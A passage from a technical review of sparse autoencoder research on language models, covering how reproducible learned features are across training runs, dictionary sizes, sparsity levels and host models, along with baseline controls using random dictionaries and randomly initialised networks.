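Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the feature's decoder direction in the reference SAE, $d_j^{(k)}$ is a direction in run $k$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 runs has a reappearance probability of 0.8.

The average was about 0.75, so another run contains a match for roughly three-quarters of a dictionary's features. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the matching rule is looser because it ignores the encoder, and the model, layer and dictionary size also differ.

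Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between, which the average also doesn't show. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The table shows three of the SAE types they compared at similar sparsity.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
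|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

This supports Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs agree more between runs, but the ReLU SAE also reconstructs the activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the TopK SAEs, which had levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

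To test whether the unstable features do anything, the team deleted random groups of features from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so the team deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Explained variance still fell only slightly when they deleted unstable features, and much further when they deleted stable ones. The result was the same when they put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

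This is good evidence that the stable features contribute most on ordinary text, but weaker evidence that the unstable ones can be ignored. The test controls for how often features fire but not for how strongly, and more of the stable features fire strongly. It also averages over all text, so a feature that matters a great deal in a few rare passages would barely affect the result, even though safety researchers are often looking for rare behaviour.

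Unstable and stable features also differ in content. Among features whose automatic descriptions predicted their activity well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature fires on words beginning with "wr", while a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

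### Different features, same subspace

An unstable feature might be noise. Alternatively, each SAE might describe the same part of the activation space in a different way, which is known as basis ambiguity. Suppose some of the model's activity lies in a plane and spreads evenly in all directions. One SAE covers the plane with three features, 120 degrees apart:

$$(1, 0), \quad (-0.5, 0.87), \quad (-0.5, -0.87)$$

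Another SAE learns the same triangle of directions, turned by 60 degrees:

$$(-1, 0), \quad (0.5, -0.87), \quad (0.5, 0.87)$$

Both can rebuild the point $(0, 1.74)$ exactly:

$$1 \cdot (1, 0) + 2 \cdot (-0.5, 0.87) = (0, 1.74) = 1 \cdot (-1, 0) + 2 \cdot (0.5, 0.87)$$

Each dictionary uses two features with a total strength of 3, so the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty are the same for both. They are also equal on average over the whole plane, so training does not favor either triangle. Yet no feature in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in the other, so the overlap at a threshold of 0.7 is zero.

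Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this mechanism could produce instability, using artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although they occupied a similar region from run to run.

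The pattern was similar in GPT-2. The main directions along which one run's unstable features lie captured almost as much of another run's unstable features as the other run's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run also worked about as well on another.

The region in GPT-2, however, is much larger than a plane. By the team's measure of effective dimension, the unstable features fill the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large samples of stable features. Two sets that each fill more than half of a space will overlap considerably whatever they represent. The classifier is therefore more persuasive evidence than the overlap, because it shows that the unstable features differ from the rest in the same way in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues present basis ambiguity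 as one cause of instability and do not claim it explains every unstable feature.

The instability can also be partly avoided. The team pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible ones and briefly trained an SAE built from them. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, but this method requires training several SAEs to obtain one.

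### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Researchers usually judge whether an SAE has trained long enough by its reconstruction error. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this is a poor guide to whether the features have stopped changing. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, for three language models and four types of SAE.

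The SAEs needed little training data to reconstruct activations well. The team measured how much of the model's predictive ability survives when the reconstruction replaces the activations. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the score was 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. That SAE had well over a thousand features active per token, which makes reconstruction easier, but much sparser SAEs showed the same pattern. Learning features that matched the reference took more data. The table shows how many features in each smaller run had a counterpart in the reference, first requiring only that the encoder and decoder matchings agree on the counterpart, and then also requiring both similarities to be above 0.7.

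| SAE on Gemma 2 2B | Training tokens | Same counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Two features can differ even when there is agreement that they are counterparts. In one loosely matched pair, the feature from the small run fired on words about medicine, especially cancer, while its counterpart fired on mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a closely matched pair, both features fired on comparative adjectives and adverbs.

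Even these figures may be too favourable. Ghosh and colleagues give the position of each feature in three example pairs, and in two of them the position is the same in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With tens of thousands of features, this would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random values. The runs probably shared a seed, as in Gemma Scope, in which case some of the agreement comes from the common starting point. It is also unclear whether the small runs had less training as well as less data, because the team writes that it kept the number of optimisation steps fixed but also that it used each activation only once.

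The paper includes a theorem that appears to promise better. For two trained SAEs with parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$, it measures the distance between their decoder directions as

$$d_D(\theta, \theta') = \min_{P} \left\lVert D(\theta) - D(\theta') P \right\rVert_F$$

where the columns of $D$ are the decoder directions scaled to length one, $P$ puts the features in a different order, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is zero if the dictionaries contain the same directions. The theorem states that if one SAE trains on all the data and another on a fixed random fraction of it, this distance shrinks towards zero as the total amount of data grows. The same is true for the encoders.

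The proof assumes that both runs have the same objective, that the average loss on each sample approaches the true average, that training approaches the best possible solution, and that all the best solutions contain the same features. The last assumption, called identifiability, presupposes most of what the retraining experiments are meant to test. It fails for the two triangles above, which are equally good solutions with different features. The assumption about training is also doubtful if, as Paulo and Belrose argue, SAEs get stuck in different local optima. The theorem describes only the limit, so it does not show how close two dictionaries will be after 50 million tokens or 50 billion. Ghosh and colleagues state that more data alone does not guarantee recovery.

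### Comparison with random dictionaries

Two papers from workshops at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, ask what score two dictionaries would get by chance. This matters most for averages of nearest matches, because searching a large dictionary for the best match produces some similarity even if the dictionary is random. For $F$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected best match is roughly

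$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

With 16,384 directions, this gives about 0.16 in 768 dimensions and 0.39 in 128 dimensions, both slight overestimates. An average similarity of 0.35 would therefore be well above chance in GPT-2 but could arise by chance in a much smaller model.

Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives a more exact baseline of this kind, which agrees with simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03%. Liu applied it to SAEs trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Their reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when the similarity between runs was still no better than chance. The similarity then rose for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random baseline. On Pythia-410M, with enough training, the similarity between runs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline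 across dictionaries of different sizes.

Liu also found that a high score partway through training can be spurious. Restarting dead features during training, a common technique, raised the similarity between runs to 0.888 after 10 passes, but the score then fell below that of SAEs trained without the technique.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same delay in experiments with limited computing power. Reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement on when features fire and what they do improved more slowly. The paper recommends reporting all of these measures because none is sufficient alone.

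Chance cannot explain the main results on larger models, including the 42% and even the 2.2%, because random dictionaries with hundreds of dimensions would have practically no matches at a threshold of 0.7. But a random dictionary is a weak baseline because it ignores the shape of the activations, which is the same for every SAE trained on them. Gerasimov and colleagues used a stronger baseline, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable in those SAEs, which suggests that the stable features of the trained GPT-2 depend on something it learned.

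### Consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, dispute the pessimistic reading of these results. They argue that consistency between runs is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their measure averages the similarity of all one-to-one pairs, ignoring its sign:

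$$\mathrm{PW\text{-}MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{F} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \left|\cos\left(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

On the residual stream of Pythia-160M, the similarity score was 0.82 for TopK SAEs, 0.74 for Gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a feature fires and how strongly), 0.49 for JumpReLU SAEs and 0.47 for standard ReLU SAEs. More common features had higher similarity, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. Matched features with higher similarity also had more similar descriptions. A language model rated how alike the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 1.7 for the least similar pairs and 8.3 for the most similar.

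The score of 0.82 conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it appears to, because 0.82 is an average similarity while 42% is a share of features, and Song and colleagues' dictionaries were half the size. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest consistency, which for TopK was the sparsest, with 20 active features per token. The score therefore shows what is possible with tuning, as they intended, rather than what a typical published SAE achieves.

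The rankings of SAE types are harder to reconcile, and no type has proved reliably more consistent than the others across studies. Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent and ReLU the least, but Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more consistent than TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One likely reason is that many of Song and colleagues' ReLU features were dead or almost never fired, which lowers an average over the whole dictionary. The ranking also changed between models, with JumpReLU rising to 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B.

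Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding. If two dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly with $k$ active features, and if no two different combinations of $k$ features ever give the same result, then a suitable set of

$$n = k \binom{F}{k}^2$$

data points forces the dictionaries to be identical, apart from the order and scale of the features. For 16,384 features with 20 active, $n$ is about $10^{133}$. The SAEs trained on 500 million tokens and did not reconstruct them perfectly. The theorem shows that sparsity can in principle single out one dictionary, but it cannot explain the scores on real models. Song and colleagues accept that the condition on the data is impossible to verify, and treat their high scores as empirical evidence only.

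Reporting consistency is nonetheless sensible, because it takes only two or three training runs and exposes differences that reconstruction error does not. But if researchers start to optimise it, they may end up choosing worse dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the SAE's encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best feature strengths for each activation separately. On Pythia-160M, one version scored 0.84 for consistency but contained 3,191 near-duplicate features, while a version with an extra penalty against duplicates had none and scored 0.81.

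### Low overlap and the model's own units

The retraining results refute one version of the claim that features are the model's own units, the version in which a trained SAE gives a complete list of them. If that were true, SAEs from two training runs on the same model would have the same features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are better seen as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space".

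SAEs can disagree even when true features exist, so the results do not show that the model has no units of its own. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, there were 80 true features and the SAEs had room for 160. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other, because different runs filled the spare places differently. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, the 20 features in the plane were as real as the other 80, but the SAEs still failed to identify them.

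Some of the disagreement between runs on real models clearly comes from the training method. Across two language models and two image models, Choi and colleagues' procedure raised the average similarity between runs to 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six types of SAE but only 1.9% above the best. If a better algorithm finds more of the same features each time, earlier runs disagreed at least partly because they failed to find those features. In their tests on artificial data, methods that agreed more between runs also recovered more of the true features (correlation 0.90).

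Parts of the activation space may instead have no preferred directions. For example, a model might use a whole plane to represent something circular, such as the days of the week. No particular directions in that plane would be the true features, so better training could not find them. Current retraining experiments cannot distinguish this case from one in which the plane contains true features that SAEs fail to find, because individual features recur poorly in both.

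Features that recur are better candidates for units of the model, especially common ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) supports this by proving that, under certain conditions, dictionaries too small to hold every true feature still recover the most prevalent ones. But recurrence is not proof, as the cluster of rarely active features in Nanda's replication shows. A stable feature also needs evidence that the model uses it. The deletion tests on GPT-2 provide that evidence for the stable features as a group, but not for any individual feature.

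## How dictionary size, sparsity and the host model change the result

Two SAE training runs that differ only in their seed produce partly different dictionaries. Researchers who repeat a study on another model usually change more than the seed, including the number of features, the number active per token and the layer. Each of these choices also affects which features the SAE learns.

### Splitting and absorption

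When a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. This is called feature splitting, and a standard example is the base64 feature that became three in Bricken and colleagues' study. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports another example in Gemma Scope, where one SAE had separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Such splits do little harm because a person can easily recognise both parts.

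Feature absorption is harder to notice. A broad feature keeps its apparent meaning but stops firing on some examples because a narrower feature covers them. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate feature fires on "short", and its decoder direction contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. When the team switched off the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell far more than when they switched off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature's direction, switching that feature off no longer had a significant effect.

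Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Let $a$ and $b$ be directions of length one, at right angles, for "starts with S" and "short". On the word "short" the activation contains $a + b$, which an SAE can write in two ways:

$$1 \cdot a + 1 \cdot b \;=\; 1.41 \cdot \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two separate features with a total strength of 2 and one combined feature with a strength of 1.41 can both reconstruct the same activation exactly. The combined feature has a lower loss because its sparsity penalty is smaller, so the "starts with S" feature stops firing on inputs that the combined feature covers. In a toy model with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but this effect, called absorption, appeared when one feature could fire only together with another.

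Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was worse in wider and sparser SAEs. This is a safety concern because a feature that seems to detect deception could have exceptions that nobody has noticed.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether some dictionary size yields a "canonical" set of features, one that is unique and complete and whose features cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2.

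A procedure called stitching tested completeness by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature was classed as novel and added if its highest cosine similarity with the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Otherwise it was swapped, along with any similar features, for its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Adding novel features usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, while adding the others without removing their counterparts usually made it worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

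In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of the 657 fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was also unusually bad at reconstructing text containing the phrase. Differences between training runs cannot explain most of these missing matches, because 94% of features had a close match in comparisons between SAEs of the same size.

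To test whether features can be broken down, the team trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

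Leask and colleagues attribute composite features, which combine simpler ones, to the sparsity penalty. For example, a dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, but a blue square then activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have a separate feature for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one.

The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence for composition. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A model might also store Einstein as a single unit near related concepts, and its direction would still break down into science and Germany.

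In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg reach a more optimistic conclusion. Their theory assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features. It predicts that SAEs recover more of them as they grow, starting with the most common. For a dictionary of size $m$, it guarantees recovery of feature $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

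Here $p_i$ is the share of texts on which feature $i$ is active, features are ordered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the features that do not fit. This guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features the guarantee covers grows only with $\sqrt{m}$.

The experimental results were better than the guarantee requires. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. At the usual threshold of 0.7, about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs. When the team instead matched features by when they fire, 60% had a match for one model and 66% for the other.

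They also found that a broad feature can disappear and then return as the SAE grows. In the smallest SAE, the best feature for the initial letter "a" fired on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% with 2,048 features, because narrower features such as "ab" fired instead, and rose to 95% with 131,072. The theory explains this with three concepts: pet, dog and cat. If the SAE has only two features, the best choices are "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and neither fires on all pets. With three, it can learn each concept separately, but a text about a dog then needs two active features instead of one. The dip disappeared when the team allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest.

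The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. About 70% of 4,096 features is some 2,900, little more than 2% of the largest dictionary. Most of a small SAE's features can therefore survive in a larger one even though the small SAE lacks nearly everything else in it. The studies also treated sparsity differently, which matters because a tight limit on active features should produce composites. Leask and colleagues kept the penalty fixed, and L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew, although they report similar persistence with 128 throughout.

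Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues disagree about whether features become more or less composite as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues describe the features of a large dictionary as combinations of those in a small one, while Peng and colleagues describe the small dictionary's features as combinations of those in the large one. Each analysis assumes that one dictionary contains the basic units. Peng and colleagues found that features for different two-letter beginnings overlapped much less in their largest SAE than in one a quarter of its size (a median cosine of 0.008 compared with 0.144). But the larger SAE also had twice as many active features, so its size may not be the cause. A meta-SAE trained on a large, less sparse dictionary for GPT-2 would be a fairer test. Until someone runs it, the more optimistic result, that features become less composite, applies only to embedding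 models. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step.

### The number of active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that a wrong one damages the features. Researchers often choose L0 by preference, trading accuracy for simplicity.

With a low L0, an SAE can reconstruct the data better with the wrong dictionary than with the correct one. Suppose the true features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each with strength 1 when active, and the SAE can use only one feature per token. The first feature is active half the time when the second is, and rarely otherwise. With the correct dictionary, the squared error is 0 when the second feature appears alone and 1 when both appear, for an average of 0.5. If the SAE tilts its second direction to $(0.5, 0.87)$, the errors become 0.25 and 0.13, for an average of 0.19.

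Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in toy models. One model had five true features, with an average of two active at a time. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution, mixing correlated features together. When two features tended to exclude each other, each direction picked up a negative component of the other. In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary under the same limit (4.88). Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many remained correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully recover them.

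Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the team measured how much decoder directions overlap, using the average absolute cosine over all pairs of features. Features that mix several concepts tend to overlap more. In the toy model, overlap was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near this value also did best at sparse probing, in which a simple classifier detects known concepts from a few features. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the paper concludes that most public SAEs are too sparse. If so, steering with one of their features would often affect several concepts at once.

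The best L0 depends on the concept and the test, so 200 is not a general rule. The curve for one layer of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range, and at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. In the earlier absorption study, which also used Gemma 2 2B, features for first letters were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Consistency between runs may not be a good guide to the best L0. Song and colleagues' most consistent setting was also their sparsest, and an SAE that is too sparse might mix the same correlated features in every run.

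*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested recovery under harder conditions and defined success and failure in advance. The artificial data had 256 true features in 64 dimensions, with about four to eight active at a time. In some conditions, certain features could fire only when a "parent" feature did. Plascencia trained 20 ReLU SAEs for each of ten combinations of sparsity penalty, dictionary size and share of these nested features. An SAE counted as successful if every true feature had its own match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

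None of the 200 SAEs succeeded, and only 0.42% of true features had a match, although the reconstructions were nearly perfect. No SAE merged two true features into one direction by the study's definition, although theory predicts merging for a single nested pair. With 256 learned features and half the pairs nested, the typical true feature's best cosine similarity to a learned feature rose from 0.47 at the weakest sparsity penalty to 0.73 at the second-strongest, then fell to 0.58 at the strongest. Doubling the dictionary at one setting raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Twice as much training made almost no difference at the one setting where Plascencia tried it. None of another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the more usual small random batches, succeeded either, though a third of them had too few features to succeed.

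This is strong evidence that low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has found the true features. It is weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because all the main runs used the same set of true directions and the oldest SAE design. The SAEs were also far from sparse. Roughly 75 to 125 features were active on each example, an L0 that is much too high by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard, so the study does not show how SAEs would perform at the correct L0.

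### Massive activations in the host model

The same recipe can also give different results on different language models. In many transformers, a few dimensions of the residual stream take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten models from five families. In the middle layers, a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounted for 70% to 99.9% of all variation.

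This distorts explained variance. If PC1 accounts for a share $w$ of the variation and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share outside PC1} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w}$$

An SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component.

PC1 also makes some features unstable. Suppose it points along $(1, 0)$ and the SAE has to rebuild $(10, 0)$. The SAE can use one feature with direction $(1, 0)$ at strength 10, or two features with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each at strength 8.33, whose vertical parts cancel. A TopK SAE doesn't penalise strength, so both solutions are equally good as long as it has features to spare, and different runs end up with different combinations. A penalty on strength favours the single feature,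 because the pair has a total strength of 16.7. Switching off one of the pair also leaves a large vertical error, which makes that feature look very important to the model.

Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions, then checked how many of the top 50 had a match in another run. The table shows the results for six models.

| Model | Variation along PC1 | Top 50 matched, TopK | Top 50 matched, ReLU with penalty |
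|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

Important features of TopK SAEs appear highly reproducible in Gemma but poorly reproducible in GPT-2, so the conclusion depends on which model a team tests. Two further experiments support the proposed cause. Adding a penalty on strength to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of matched features from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction. Removing PC1 before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in all the affected models.

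But massive activations do not explain most of the disagreement between runs. Across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of features had a match even after the correction. The unstable features that reconstruct PC1 make up only about 1% of the features that fire, which is also why the result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more as a group.

The result also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component accounts for 93% to 94% of the variation at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer, where 96% of the top 50 features had a match without any correction.

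### Similarity between models

Conceptual replications on other models also assume universality. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this assumption on pairs of related models, including two sizes of Pythia and two of Gemma 2. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activity was most similar. They then compared how the features are arranged within each model, because the models' residual streams can differ in dimension, which prevents taking cosines directly between the paired directions.

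One measure, SVCCA, finds linear transformations that align the two models' features and reports the correlation after alignment. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead calculates the distances between all pairs of features in each model and correlates the two sets of distances. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, although random pairings scored close to zero. The features therefore align well after a flexible transformation, but the distances between them agree much less. Middle layers were generally the most similar.

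These scores cover only 10% to 30% of the feature pairs in the main comparisons, because the team dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features shared a counterpart. The samples were also small, at 22,500 to 30,000 tokens for most pairs, so rare features hardly fired. The pairing requires models that divide text into the same tokens, so the team compared closely related models rather than models as different as Claude and Llama.

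Peng and colleagues compared models from different developers, Google's Gemini embedding model and Nvidia's Nemotron. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, of which 11,000 (8%) had a counterpart in the other SAE whose activity correlated at 0.7 or more. With a threshold of 0.5, the share was about 21%. Shared features included ones for trade tariffs and comments in computer code. Some features seem to recur across models, which supports the weak version of universality, but the overlap is too low to assume that any particular feature will recur.

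### What a replication should match or report

A direct replication should match all the settings below. A conceptual replication cannot, but it should report them.

- Dictionary size and the L0 actually reached. The penalty coefficient is not enough, because the same coefficient can produce a different L0 on another model.
- The type of SAE, including whether its loss penalises the strength of features.
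- The layer, the place within it, and the share of variation along PC1 there. Explained variance should also exclude PC1.
- Which tokens the researchers left out. Dropping the first token cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.
- Any rescaling of the activations. For one of OpenAI's SAEs on GPT-2, the unexplained share outside PC1 is 10.9 times the overall figure on the raw activations, but only 1.03 times after the rescaling used in training.
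- The amount and source of the training text. When Lan and colleagues used their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% of feature pairs survived their filters, compared with 20% to 30% for public SAEs, some of which had trained on about 8 billion.
- The rule for matching features. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, because the point at which added features stopped helping was different.

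Published descriptions of SAEs do not always include every training detail. The Qwen Scope developers removed extreme activations before training their public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, but did not state the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan had to try three plausible values. All three removed about 0.8% of the activations in the tested layers and gave similar results, so the omission did little harm in this case.

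## Controls with random networks, random dictionaries and plain neurons

An interpretability score of 0.90 means little unless we know what a meaningless dictionary would score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict emotional situations. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

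Large dictionaries carry the same risk. If a test wrongly passes one meaningless feature in a thousand, about 74 features will pass in a dictionary of 73,728 meaningless ones. Meloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate with stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

Researchers have tried three controls for SAEs: SAEs trained on networks with random weights, SAEs with some parts fixed at random values, and the individual neurons that SAEs were meant to improve on.

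### Networks with random weights

If SAE features show what a model has learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should find few interpretable features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five variants of each Pythia model they studied, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The variants differ in which weights are random and in how they treat the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

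| Variant | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Random, as above | Trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting values, before any training | Starting values |
| Noise control | Trained | New random noise every time a token occurs |

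Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. The team sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions with a method called fuzzing. In fuzzing, the language model is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

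The trained and random networks scored similarly, and both scored far from the noise control. They were also closer to each other than to the control on standard measures of SAE quality, such as explained variance. Another common measure is how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. This measure is uninformative here because a random network predicts text badly even with its original activations.

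A random network can produce interpretable features because the text has structure. The word "though" enters the network as the same vector each time, and the random layers transform that vector without erasing it. An SAE can then learn a feature for "though", and a language model can easily describe that feature. The noise control removes this regularity by giving "though" a different vector at every occurrence.

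Heap and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. Suppose a network's input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of sparse features, $D$ contains their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The same sparse features $z$ remain, along new directions $WD$. The team also considered whether random networks create or sharpen such structure themselves. They found some evidence for both explanations in toy models and did not decide between them.

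The measure that did separate trained from random networks was how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation, in its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. The entropy of the feature is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "though" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise, and features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

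Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness and is useful only alongside an interpretability score. The noise control had the highest entropy because its features had no consistent tokens to respond to. How often features recur between training runs also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, as Gerasimov and colleagues found with GPT-2.

This control doesn't undermine the claim that features are interpretable in the sense that a description predicts when they fire, since that is also true of features from random networks. It does weaken the inference that features are the model's own units, because a dictionary can get a high average score even if its features mainly track individual words in the text. But the control doesn't account for features such as the Golden Gate Bridge one, because random weights contain no information that words in different languages refer to the same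 bridge.

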